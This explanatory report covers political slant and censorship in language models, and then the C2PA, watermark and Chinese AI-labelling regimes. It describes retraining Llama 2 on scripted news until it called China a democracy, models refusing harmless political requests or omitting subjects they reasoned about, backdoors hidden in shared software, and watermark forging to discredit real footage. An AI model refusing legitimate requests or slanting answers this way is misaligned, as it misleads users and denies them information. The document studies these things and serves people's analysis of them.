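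To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers then gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, extra training on scripted Chinese news. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The original model called China an autocracy, but after 64,000 articles the retrained model called it a democracy.

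Waight and colleagues found signs of the same thing in commercial models. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, and had assistants compare the answers without knowing which was which. The assistants judged the answer from the Chinese prompt more favourable to Beijing 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it about half the time.

The pattern extends beyond China. Across 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language, models gave more favourable answers about the government in the local language where the press was less free. This finding is a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what text their models are trained on. Those tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Messing, one of the paper's authors, has repeated several of them on current models and reports that the slant persists, with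 a correlation of -0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages.

Censors deleted posts and editors printed scripts on the Chinese internet, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models inherited the result, including refusals of a sort. Neither company trained its models to praise Xi. Ball and Hackemann cite Noels and colleagues, among others, as evidence that Western models censor themselves when people write to them in simplified Chinese. They also cite Huang and colleagues, who compared DeepSeek's R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high, for the claim that DeepSeek amplifies the Party's positions on Taiwan and relations with the United States.

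Deliberate refusal and slant inherited from training data produce different patterns of behaviour. Pan and Xu found that the language of the prompt mattered less than where the developer was based. If missing data were the only cause, prompts in Chinese should cause most of the problems in any model. Missing data also cannot explain why a model would reason about a subject and then leave it out of the answer. Liu and colleagues asked Chinese models to classify requests instead of carrying them out. The three models that completed the task recognised political criticism as harmless to public order, in the sense that it did not organise anyone, 95.2 per cent of the time, yet they still refused many such requests.

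None of this proves that a regulator ordered any particular refusal. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's home region affects its data, choice of languages and moderation rules, and that outsiders struggle to separate these influences.

Developers who filter training data to keep a model from inheriting a slant are using a method that censors also use. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model designed to represent languages more equally, whose developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training data. They argue that Russian law has suppressed other views on some topics, and that Russian text on LGBT topics, for example, has mostly reflected the state's view since Russia widened its restrictions on "LGBT propaganda" in 2023. They therefore filtered Russian text by topic as well. They also cite decisions by Latvia's media regulator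 against sites linked to Russian state media.

Choosing what to filter is a judgement about content, and a Russian official could fairly say so. But unlike in the Chinese system, the developers chose the filter themselves and described it publicly, and users who dislike it can pick another model.

### Is the danger exaggerated?

Ball and Hackemann consider the objection that censors have other tools, such as banning a model outright. Censors do have such tools, but a ban also deprives the country of the technology. Alignment lets a government have a capable chatbot industry while controlling what the chatbots tell people. This control is also harder to notice than a ban, because a user who gets a smooth answer about Taiwan sees no error page.

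Democracies have some legal protection against manipulated or censored models. The EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act restrict manipulation and require companies to report on risks, and the First Amendment would probably stop Washington from ordering a company to censor its model. Ball and Hackemann accept this with two reservations. Such laws need a state that is willing and able to check foreign models as well as domestic ones. In the United States, the First Amendment may also protect a private owner who slants a chatbot, so the courts would be little help in another case like Grok's.

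Although these methods are easy to misuse, Ball and Hackemann reject the libertarian case for no longer improving them. Libertarians argue that adults can decide what to read, and that Microsoft does not inspect every Word document for dangerous content. Ball and Hackemann point to reported suicides linked to poorly aligned chatbots, to criminals and terrorists who could use an unguarded model, and to the growing number of tasks that AI systems carry out with little supervision.

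Another reason to think that stopping would hurt safety more than censorship is that safety needs more reliable methods. The political scientist Margaret Roberts, whom Liu and colleagues cite, showed that censorship can work as friction, because making information harder to get deters most people even if determined users still reach it. A censor can therefore tolerate a filter that misses one request in twenty, but a safety team worried about nerve agents cannot. Methods crude enough to satisfy only a censor are already published, and most of the remaining work is on reliability.

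Better reliability has a drawback, because a model whose restrictions always held would stop dissidents as well as poisoners from getting around them. People who want to preserve such workarounds compare them to the virtual private networks (VPNs) that citizens use to get past internet blocks.

### What is safe to share with a rival?

If the same methods can serve both safety and censorship, a government might hesitate to do any safety research with a country that censors. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines which kinds of joint research are least risky. The risks it considers are that the work would make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets, or let the rival do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. RLHF carries the first risk because it makes models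 more useful as well as safer.

They judge research on verification and on common protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations, but they do not rule out sharing infrastructure and evaluations. Their four risks do not include censorship. It is added in the last column of the table, based on Ball and Hackemann's argument.

| Area | Example | Security worry | Value to a censor |
|---|---|---|---|
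| Verification | Checking how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may see sensitive hardware | Almost none, unless it identifies who made a piece of content |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States may bend standards to their own advantage | Depends on the wording |
| Infrastructure | Shared testing software or computers | A rival may repurpose or tamper with it | Small, since testing software that accepts any list of prompts is already public |
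| Evaluations | Joint tests of what models can do | Test methods may reveal secrets or help a rival improve its models | High if the tests cover false or political content |

Verification does well on both counts. An inspector who confirms the size of a training run learns nothing about how to make a chatbot avoid a subject. Protocols are mostly agreements on what both sides already know, so they reveal few secrets. Their wording still matters, as it does for the US–China incident channel.

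Military secrecy and censorship make different kinds of joint evaluation difficult. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could avoid sensitive subjects such as cyberattacks and work together on others, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content. This is sensible advice for protecting military secrets, but false content is a poor choice of subject where censorship is concerned, because the two governments would have to agree on which answers are false. In a joint test on nerve agents, they could agree on the right result, but each would be reluctant to show the other its questions.

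Early experiments suggest a way to run such tests without revealing the questions, according to Bucknall and colleagues. But secrecy would hide political questions as well as chemical ones, and a developer could not easily tell which kind its model had failed. Testers could guard against this by first running the hidden questions on models from several other countries, as Naseh's team did with R1, and dropping any that only one country's models refuse.

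## How do Western systems record where content came from?

Two governments that cannot agree on which answers are false might still agree on how to record which camera or AI tool made a picture, and Dong's proposal for compatible provenance standards depends on this. Companies in the United States and Europe already record origin by attaching a signed record to a file or hiding a watermark in the content itself.

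The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and three other companies founded in 2021. Users see its records under the name Content Credentials. In October 2023, Leica became the first maker to put them in a consumer camera, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Gutelle (2026) reported that TikTok joined the steering committee in July 2026.

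### How a C2PA record works

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded bridge with a camera that supports the standard.

1. The camera writes statements about the picture, which the standard calls assertions. They might give the camera model, the time and the place.
2. The camera calculates a hash of the image, which is a short number that depends on every byte of the file. With SHA-256, a common method, the number is 256 bits long, and changing one pixel produces a completely different one. The hash ties the record to this picture and no other.
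3. The camera lists the hashes of all the statements in a "claim" and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a public certificate, but only the holder of the key can produce it. The statements and the signed claim together form a manifest.
4. When a reader opens the picture, the viewing software recalculates the hashes, checks the signature, and checks the certificate against a list of trusted signers. Trust in the whole record rests on who signed it, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification. A trusted time-stamp lets the software confirm years later that the certificate was valid on the day.
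5. A picture editor crops and brightens the photo. On export, the editing program writes a second manifest with a new hash, signs it with its own key, and keeps the camera's manifest as part of the history.

A reader who clicks on the "CR" icon beside the published photo can see which camera took it and which program cropped and brightened it. The history is a summary, because C2PA advises software makers to write a manifest only at significant moments, such as creation or export. If someone alters the photo in a program that does not support the standard, the old hash no longer matches, so the viewing software can report that the file has changed since the last signature, but not how.

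### What a valid or missing record proves

A valid record is good evidence that a particular device or program produced a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not show that the picture is true. A camera will sign a photo of a staged scene, or of a screen playing an AI video. The Nepal landslide clip, which was genuine but had a false caption, could have passed every check.

The signer can also be wrong or dishonest. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes an experiment with one AI-made image that contained a watermark. When the researchers attached an honest manifest, the public Content Credentials checking tool identified the image as AI-generated. When they attached a manifest that described the image as edited by a person, the tool repeated that description and did not mention AI. The tool reads the manifest but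 does not look for watermarks. Comparing the manifest with the watermark would have revealed the contradiction, and software that can read each one already exists.

A missing record proves nothing, because most cameras and many programs never write one, and taking a screenshot or uploading a file usually removes the record. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warns that someone can also strip a record and sign a false one, or paste a copy of the "CR" icon onto a picture that has no record.

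### Invisible watermarks

Google's SynthID instead changes the content itself. In images, a neural network changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and a detector finds the changes. In text, the system slightly shifts the odds of a model picking each next word, following a secret pattern. A detector then uses the pattern to check whether the words tend to follow it. A single sentence provides very little evidence, so the method needs a long passage.

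A watermark can survive a screenshot because it is in the pixels. The experiment with the mislabelled image also measured how much of a watermark's hidden data a detector could read after the image was damaged. The detector read 99.8 per cent of the bits correctly on average after ordinary JPEG compression, and at least 90 per cent after cropping or a simulated screenshot. On images without a watermark, it scored about 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

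A watermark holds little information. It can show that a certain company's AI made an image, but not who edited it or how. Ordinary viewers also need a detector to check for the watermark, and the company may not share it. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), no watermark is safe from a skilled attacker who can study the watermarking model itself. Watermark detectors also can't identify content from AI tools whose makers add no watermark.

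Forged watermarks are a particular worry where governments censor. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication*, copying a watermark from one image to another is difficult but possible. A censor who managed it could put an AI watermark on real flood footage and invite the public to check it with a detector, which would wrongly identify the footage as AI-generated.

Because the two methods fail in different ways, companies have begun to combine them. OpenAI now puts both C2PA records and SynthID watermarks in images from ChatGPT. Its *Advancing content provenance* explains that uploads, resizing and screenshots can destroy the records. A watermark can also contain a pointer to a C2PA record, so software can find the record again after a platform has removed it from the file.

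### The law in Europe

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that supply AI systems must mark the images, video, audio and text those systems produce in a form that software can read, and must give people a way to detect the mark. They can use C2PA, a watermark or another method, but do not have to keep a full history of edits.

People and organisations that use AI professionally have a separate duty to tell viewers when they publish a deepfake. The law defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic or truthful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) classify a politician giving an invented speech as a deepfake, but not a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. AI-written text that informs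 the public on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved one of these dates. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The August date for labelling deepfakes did not change.

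The Commission also published a code of practice on 10 June, which independent experts drafted. Companies do not have to sign it, but Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026).

Article 50 has a wide exemption for private people. If the man who faked the Xipeng flood had lived in Lyon and posted purely as a hobby, he would not have had to label the video. If he had earned regular income from his videos, he would have counted as a professional user and would have had to label it. In either case, the company behind his AI tool would have had to mark the file.

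Satire and art get a lighter disclosure rule. A satirist who puts a real politician in an absurd AI-made scene must still disclose the use of AI, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The scene must be evidently satirical, and a partly informative work needs the ordinary label. This is hard on a spoof news bulletin, where the joke may depend on viewers believing it at first. The satirist has to label the work but does not have to take it down.

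The Commission also says that a label should not affect whether a platform judges content to be illegal. A fake can be defamatory even if it is labelled, and a missing label does not make it illegal under other laws. This keeps the European rule on origin separate from content control.

### The law in California

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. It covers providers whose AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly available in the state, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). These providers must put a hidden mark in AI-made images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer a free tool that detects content from their own systems.

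The duties on platforms may matter more. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must look for standard origin data, show it to users and stop removing it. Camera makers' duties begin in 2028. The EU's AI Act only encourages platforms to preserve marks, although the Digital Services Act lists prominent labels among the ways the largest platforms can reduce risks.

| | EU, Article 50 | California |
|---|---|---|
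| Content | Images, video, audio and text | Images, video and audio |
| Hidden mark | Required | Required |
| Visible label | Required on deepfakes and some text | The user's choice |
| Satire and art | Lighter disclosure | No special rule needed, since the visible label is optional |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |
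| Enforcement | Public authorities | The attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel |

A large company can face much higher penalties in Europe than in California. A single violation lasting a year would cost about $1.8 million in California, while the European maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million.

### Do platforms keep and show the records?

Several groups have tested this by posting AI-made files to social media and waiting for labels to appear.

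In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found labels on only 169 of 516 posts. The same month, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that all eight platforms removed the C2PA record from a video made with OpenAI's Sora. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to open and that did not mention AI.

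Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* shows that the results were somewhat better by March 2026, though not at Instagram. In the most recent audit, *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI tools for a realistic image or video of a person walking down a street, and posted the 17 resulting files to four platforms on 21 September.

| Test | Sample | Posts without an AI label |
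|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 67% |
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | 7 of 8 |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 files on five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest 33%; YouTube about half; TikTok about two-thirds; Instagram 86% |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads of 17 files on four platforms | 39% overall; Instagram 18%, YouTube 38%, TikTok 41%, X 59% |

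The rates come from different files and tools, so they are only a rough measure of progress. Instagram's true failure rate probably did not fall from 86 to 18 per cent in six months, since the later figure is based on 17 uploads.

The platforms were a bigger weak point than the AI companies in the September test. Fifteen of the 17 files contained an origin signal that free tools could find, even though the EU's grace period for older systems had not ended. The platforms missed many of these signals and stripped most of them from the files users could later download. The surviving signals were those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could detect. More usefully, TikTok wrote its own labels into downloaded files as C2PA records.

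Some of the failures come from poor coordination, which engineers could fix without settling any dispute about speech. In March, Instagram read an older metadata tag for AI content but not C2PA records, while LinkedIn did the reverse, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026) by IPTC, the news industry body that maintains the older tag. IPTC also found that Google and OpenAI were using different versions of the C2PA standard, and that Pinterest could read only OpenAI's.

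Test uploads come from people who want the system to work. Rijsbosch and colleagues also looked at real posts by searching the four platforms for words such as "flood", "war" and "Trump" and checking 400 of the results by hand. They found 43 deepfakes, 14 of which had a platform label. With so few cases, the true share of deepfakes with labels could be anywhere from about 20 to 47 per cent. The checkers counted only clear fakes, so they may have missed the most convincing ones. The deepfakes in their wider sample, which included searches for AI content, had a median of 160,000 views.

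Detection tools are unreliable too. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies, found six, and fooled five of them. So even if Washington and Beijing made their origin labels compatible, an official checking a viral video during a crisis would often find no label.

### Could origin records expose people?

Civil-liberties advocates worry that the system, if it worked, could expose the people who take pictures. A record of a picture's time, place and camera helps an editor verify it, but also helps the police find whoever took it. If someone filmed the water destroying the border gate at Gyirong, the time and place alone might reduce the suspects to a handful. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* lists systems that identify media creators, entertainers and athletes among the early products connected with the standard, so companies are already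 selling products that link origin to identity.

C2PA does not require anyone to give a name. The signature on a manifest normally belongs to the maker of the device or program. Naming a person takes a separate signed statement, which *Identity Assertion* describes as independent of the tool's own signature. This lets a photographer claim credit without forcing a dissident to reveal their name.

The second answer is redaction, which lets a later editor delete the camera's statement about location without breaking the camera's signature, because the camera signs hashes of its statements. The new manifest shows that someone removed a statement and what kind it was. Editors cannot redact the list of edits or the hash that ties the record to the image, so a forger cannot hide a manipulation in the name of privacy.

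These rules protect a witness who takes care better than one who is in a hurry. Redaction removes the location only from the new copy, so the original file still contains it, and anyone who received that file can read it. If a camera uses the same certificate for every photo, an investigator can also link an anonymous picture to photos its owner has published under their own name. Google's Pixel 10 phones avoid this by using a new key for each photo, but other makers don't have to.

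The larger weakness is that governments can make an optional feature of a standard mandatory. European law helps because the Commission says that marks should show how content was made, not who made it, and that companies should not process information about the creator for this purpose. California's law makes AI companies report data about the system, such as its name. But another government could require a phone maker to add the owner's identity to every picture, and the standard already has a place for it. China's implicit labels name the provider of the AI service, not the user.

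### Could unmarked speech become suspect?

Anyone can remove a C2PA record, so a platform that wanted to discourage removal would have to treat files without one as suspicious, according to *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026). That would hurt people with old phones and witnesses who removed the records for safety. Arosha Bandara, who studies AI labels at Britain's Open University, told The Washington Post that people might have to mistrust every photo until someone proves it real.

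So far the evidence points to the opposite problem. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research suggesting that when some content has AI labels, people may more readily believe misleading AI content that has none. Platforms would also find it hard to justify treating a missing label as a warning when a third or more of known AI files go unlabelled. This protection for unlabelled content comes from the system's failures, and it will shrink as California's rules for platforms take effect.

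A platform could also use the marks to decide what people see. Instagram reported removing or demoting 99.97 per cent of the posts it tagged as synthetic media in its EU moderation records. Those records cover only posts Instagram had acted against in some way, so the figure does not mean it suppresses nearly all AI content. It does show that a company can easily move from identifying a post's origin to limiting who sees it.

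Users need a way to challenge a wrong label, and YouTube offers a partial one. Creators can remove a label added by YouTube's internal detection system, but not one based on a more reliable signal such as a C2PA record. A creator whose file contained a forged C2PA record would therefore be unable to remove the resulting label.

The rules on identity and redaction reasonably address the fear of exposure if the witness has good tools and the government does not demand a name. They do little to prevent suspicion of unmarked speech, because a technical standard cannot control what a platform or a police officer infers from a missing record. Lawmakers would have to forbid platforms and officials from removing or demoting a post only because it lacks a record.

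## How do China's labelling rules differ from Western provenance?

China's labels record much the same facts as Western ones: that an AI tool made a file, and which company ran the tool. The laws around the labels differ more. Chinese rules require AI companies, platforms, app stores and private users to take part in labelling, and AI companies must check who their users are. The rules also forbid fake news made with AI, even if it is labelled.

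### From deepfake videos to all AI content

Chinese regulators built the system over six years. The CAC, the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued the first rules, on online audio and video, in November 2019. From January 2020, people who used deep learning or virtual reality to make unreal recordings had to mark them conspicuously and could not use them to spread false news, according to China Justice Observer. Services also had to check their users' identities. If a service found a user spreading rumours with such recordings, it had to publish a rebuttal and file information with the regulators, according to China Law & Practice's *Provisions for the Administration of Online Audio and Video Information Services* (2020).

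Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, extended the labelling duty to platforms, which had to label any unlabelled synthetic content they found before spreading it further.

Later in 2022 the regulators issued rules on "deep synthesis", their term for AI-made or AI-altered media. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) gives the text in English. The rules cover text, images and virtual scenes as well as recordings. They introduced two levels of label. Providers must attach an unobtrusive mark to everything their tools produce, and a conspicuous one to output that might mislead the public. They must also verify each user's identity, for example through a phone number or identity card, and review what users enter and what the tool makes. A provider that finds false information must rebut it, keep records and report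 it to the authorities.

The detailed rules are in the Labelling Measures, which the CAC, the police ministry, the industry ministry and the broadcasting regulator issued in March 2025. They took effect on 1 September that year together with a technical standard, GB 45438-2025. Companies must follow this standard, whereas the one for testing chatbots is only recommended.

Geopolitechs' *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* translates the Measures in full. On their own, the Measures deal with the origin of content and do not ban false content. But they are based on the deep synthesis rules and the 2023 Interim Measures, which do ban it, and the same agencies enforce all of them.

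### What the labels contain

An explicit label is one that people can see or hear. On an image or video, it must combine "AI" or "artificial intelligence" with "generated" or "synthesised". The letters must be at least 5 per cent as high as the picture's shortest side, which is 54 pixels on a phone video 1,080 pixels wide. A video must show the label from its opening frame for at least two seconds. Text can have a superscript "AI", and audio can have a spoken notice or the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

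The explicit label is compulsory only where output might confuse the public. The standard's list of typical cases includes chatbots, voice cloning, and image, music and video generators, which covers most popular services.

The implicit label is compulsory for all AI-made files. It is a short string of text in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored alongside the content. Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* sets out the fields:

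| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if AI made the content, 2 if AI may have made it, 3 if the platform suspects AI |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the AI service |
| ProduceID | The AI service's unique number for this piece of content |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform that published it |
| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for it |
| ReservedCode1 and ReservedCode2 | Optional security data, such as a digital signature |

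None of these fields identifies the ordinary user. Bond and Ren (2025), in *New AI Content Labelling Rules in China*, write that the producer's code can be a company's registration number or a citizen's identity number. The identity number is presumably for individuals who run an AI service, since the standard defines a provider as an organisation or a person.

The file keeps only one copy of the label, and each new platform's details replace the previous platform's. This saves money but loses the history that a chain of C2PA manifests would preserve. The CAC also encourages watermarks in pictures and sound but decided against making them compulsory, as it considers them technically difficult or costly for some companies.

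A user, such as a designer making an advertisement, can ask for a copy without the explicit label, though the implicit label stays in the file. The provider may agree if its contract makes the user responsible for labelling and it keeps logs, including who received the copy, for at least six months.

### What platforms have to do

Platforms must check the metadata of uploads. If it contains the implicit label, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the user declares the use of AI, the platform tells viewers that the content may be AI-generated. If neither applies but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, it tells viewers that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. In all three cases the platform writes its own code and number into the file. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously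 remove or forge a label or supply tools for doing so.

It is less clear whether platforms must detect AI-generated content, and how accurately. Zilan Qian's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Oxford China Policy Lab, 2026) treats detection as a duty. Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network technology bureau, wrote in February 2026 that the system does not make detection mandatory, because platforms differ in what they can do (translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*). The Measures specify only what a platform must do after it detects such content, and neither they nor the standard set an accuracy target, so a platform with a worse detector has less labelling to do.

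### Who enforces the rules

The CAC and the police divide the work roughly by target. According to OCPL, the CAC concentrates on companies, through campaigns called Qinglang ("clear and bright"). It checks that AI services have completed their filing, orders platforms and app stores to remove unlabelled services, and pursues sellers of label-removal tools. The police concentrate on people who spread falsehoods, through campaigns called Jingwang ("clean the web"). OCPL finds it unclear how the two refer cases to each other, and notes that the police ministry's own researchers have described ambiguity where the two agencies' powers overlap.

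The CAC's main campaign of 2026 had two phases. Legal Daily's *整治AI应用乱象 专项行动已处置账号2.6万余个* (2026) covers the opening phase, and Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reproduces the CAC's notice on the second.

| | April to early July 2026 | Reported on 2 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Missing filings, weak filters, poisoned training data, poor labelling | False information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation, harm to minors |
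| Items removed | More than 6 million | More than 5.61 million |
| Accounts acted against | More than 26,000 | More than 49,000 |
| Sites, apps and other AI products acted against | More than 14,000 | More than 2,400 |

These are separate counts, since the later total for products is smaller than the earlier one. Together they total more than 11.6 million items, but the CAC did not say how many were simply missing a label. The nearest figure is the 13,421 accounts that regulators dealt with over false information without AI labels in an earlier operation, according to a headline listed in HKCNA's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026).

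The September notice shows that a campaign against AI misuse can extend beyond deception. Its first example is a group of accounts that used AI to "remix" classic novels such as *Journey to the West*, changing the characters and inventing lurid plots for clicks. Few viewers would mistake these remixes for news, and a label would have been enough to disclose their origin, so the objection was to the content.

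### What the system misses and whom it wrongly accuses

Yu reported that in the system's first four months, AI services added labels to more than 150 billion pieces of content, and platforms put notices on more than 220 million. Dividing one figure by the other would not give a detection rate, because people never post most of what chatbots write for them. In a survey by the secretariat of TC260, the standards committee, 60 per cent of respondents found the labels effective as a warning. Yu says the system has narrowed the space for false information, but gives no before-and-after measure. The CAC's figures include no test uploads like those that Rijsbosch and colleagues made to Western platforms.

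OCPL's evidence on missed content is informal but consistent. A researcher for ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos on Xiaohongshu, a lifestyle app known abroad as Rednote, in February 2026. Qian found clearly AI-made videos without labels there and on WeChat in early June, after the new campaign had begun. In an earlier campaign, the CAC reported clearing 960,000 problematic items in two months, less than 1 per cent of the number of videos people in China upload in a single day.

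Chinese labels are as easy to lose as C2PA records. When a label is lost, platforms rely on classifiers. OCPL cites tests in which commercial detectors scored 91 per cent on fully AI-made images but 55 per cent on real photos with AI edits in one part.

Commercial interests add to the problem. ByteDance's image and video tool Dreamina gives paying users output without watermarks. The overseas version of ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.0 leaves off the visible mark by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN. Sellers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, offer to remove labels even though such services are banned.

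Platforms also mislabel human work as AI-generated. OCPL describes writers on Xiaohongshu and Weibo whose own text received AI tags, and digital artists who now livestream their drawing to prove they did it by hand. Xiaohongshu warns that it limits the reach of unlabelled AI content and may suspend or ban repeat offenders, so someone can lose an audience because of a mistaken tag. Chinese law requires AI services to have a channel for appeals, but appeals probably don't settle disputes quickly, since artists still film themselves at work. False tags also encourage people to look for ways to evade the detector, which makes detection even harder.

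The complaints OCPL collected come from writers and artists, but the same mechanism could affect witnesses to disasters. A platform that tagged genuine footage of the Gyirong flood as "suspected AI" would discredit it and could reduce its reach, without deleting anything or forging a watermark. Viewers would have no signed camera record to check the tag against, because China's system labels AI content but has no equivalent for real photographs.

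People who wrongly call something AI-made can be punished too. In August 2026 police in Yangzhou acted against a man who had falsely claimed that a carmaker's drifting video was AI-generated and had invented a story about a self-driving vehicle hitting a street cleaner (Xinhua, *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses*, 2026). The same reasoning would extend to someone who wrongly dismissed official flood footage as AI-generated, even though state media had illustrated the Gyirong mudslide with AI pictures.

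### What are the published "AI rumours" about?

The published data cannot show how many punished AI rumours are frauds, how many are fake disasters and how many are political. If nearly all were frauds and fake disasters, the Chinese system would serve a purpose that most democracies would recognise.

The police publish lists of cases on themes they choose. The July 2026 list, which included the Xipeng video, covered only floods. All fourteen cases on the August list were rumours that hurt businesses, and several involved AI-generated car crashes. Totals across the lists would therefore reflect the ministry's choice of themes.

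The CAC sorts its September examples into seven types but gives no count for any of them. Its category for false information combines fake disaster scenes, invented news stories, superstition and AI presenters who sell goods to old people with false claims, so even a count would not separate disasters from fraud. Xiaohongshu, by contrast, reports more than a million cases of AI misconduct from January to April 2026, including more than 800,000 accounts run by AI and nearly 150,000 AI-made fake posts. It does not say what the posts were about.

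None of the CAC's seven types is political. Political cases may be rare, or officials may file them under another heading or prefer not to publicize them. To find out why, a researcher would need the full set of penalty decisions, sorted by subject and by whether AI was involved.

### One flood video under three systems

Suppose a man who doesn't work in video asks an AI tool for a ten-second clip of a river flooding a real town. There has been no flood, but he posts the clip on a large video platform with the caption "happening now".

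If the tool's maker uses C2PA, which is voluntary, the tool signs a manifest that describes the clip as AI-made. Viewers who find the manifest learn which company's tool made the clip. The company may know who its customer is, but C2PA does not require it to, and the manifest has no bearing on whether the man is punished.

In the EU, the company that provides the AI tool must mark the file, and the mark should not identify the man who made the clip. As a private user, he need not label it himself. Bond and Ren point out that the AI Act puts no direct duty on the platform. The man could be punished for inventing a flood only under national law.

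In China the clip would pass through these steps:

1. Before the man can use the tool, its provider verifies his identity, for example through his phone number.
2. The tool puts a visible notice on the opening frame. It also writes the implicit label, with the value 1, its own code and a unique number for the clip.
3. The man must declare the clip as AI-made when he posts it. The platform reads the implicit label, shows viewers a notice and writes in its own code and number.
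4. If he cuts off the opening frame and strips the metadata first, he probably breaks the ban on removing labels. The platform may still tag the clip as suspected AI.
5. A provider that discovers the clip is false must rebut it, keep the records and report it.
6. The police can ask the provider which account produced the clip with that number, and the provider must cooperate.
7. The police can detain him for spreading a rumour.

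The implicit label therefore leads to a user's name only through the provider's record of its users, which existed before the labels did. In March 2025, six months before the labels became compulsory, police detained Xu for eight days over an AI-written story about a celebrity gambling away a fortune abroad. They published the result four days after Xu created the story. A unique number in every file may make such searches quicker, especially after a clip has passed through many accounts, but the police evidently found Xu without one.

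Correct labels would not necessarily protect the man in the example from punishment. The ban on using deep synthesis to spread fake news has no exception for labelled content, but the detention rule applies only if he spread the rumour deliberately. A prominent "AI-generated" notice would be some evidence that he did not mean to fool anyone, although the caption suggests he did. Xinhua's report on the August cases does not mention whether the videos had labels, so it does not show how police treat fakes that their makers openly label.

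### Could the two systems read each other's labels?

Software in either country could find the other's labels with little extra work. Chinese image labels use XMP, an open metadata format, with published field names, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted guidelines on identification methods for AI-generated synthetic image content*. C2PA is also an open standard. Read literally, the Labelling Measures might even require Chinese platforms to act on a C2PA record, because platforms must tell viewers whenever a file's metadata clearly identifies it as AI-made. However, China's technical standard describes only a field with "AIGC" in its name.

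The systems would also interfere with each other. A Chinese platform has to write its own code into an AI-made file's metadata. If the file already had a C2PA signature, a C2PA viewer would then normally report the file as altered. The platform could avoid this by signing a new manifest afterwards.

Chinese labels and Western provenance data overlap only partly in meaning. IPTC maintains a standard term for the source of a picture, which C2PA has adopted, and a Chinese label with the value 1 corresponds well to its category for AI-made media. The values 2 and 3 have no equivalent that a tool or camera would sign, because they record a user's declaration or a platform's suspicion. Foreign software should show them as declarations or suspicions, or ignore them. There is also no worldwide numbering system for pieces of content. The code for an AI service follows Chinese rules, so a foreign reader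 would need the list of codes to identify the company.

Trust in the labels is harder to arrange. The basic Chinese label is plain text that anyone with a metadata editor could add to a real photo. In August 2025, TC260 published a non-binding guide on protecting the label with digital signatures and hashes, much as C2PA does. According to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Cybersecurity Protection for AI-Generated Synthetic Content Identification Metadata*, the guide allows for security data that anyone can verify and data that only some parties can. If Chinese companies used the publicly verifiable kind, foreign software could check their signatures, provided it accepted their certificates. Western companies would also need their certificates accepted in China.

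Both sides already have a place to discuss these differences. World Standards Cooperation (2025) lists C2PA and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, as participants in a group on authenticity standards convened by the UN's telecommunications agency. Yu writes that the CAC plans technical work on "mutual recognition of implicit labels" between platforms, and separately that it wants more international exchange on labelling.

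### What data would cross the border?

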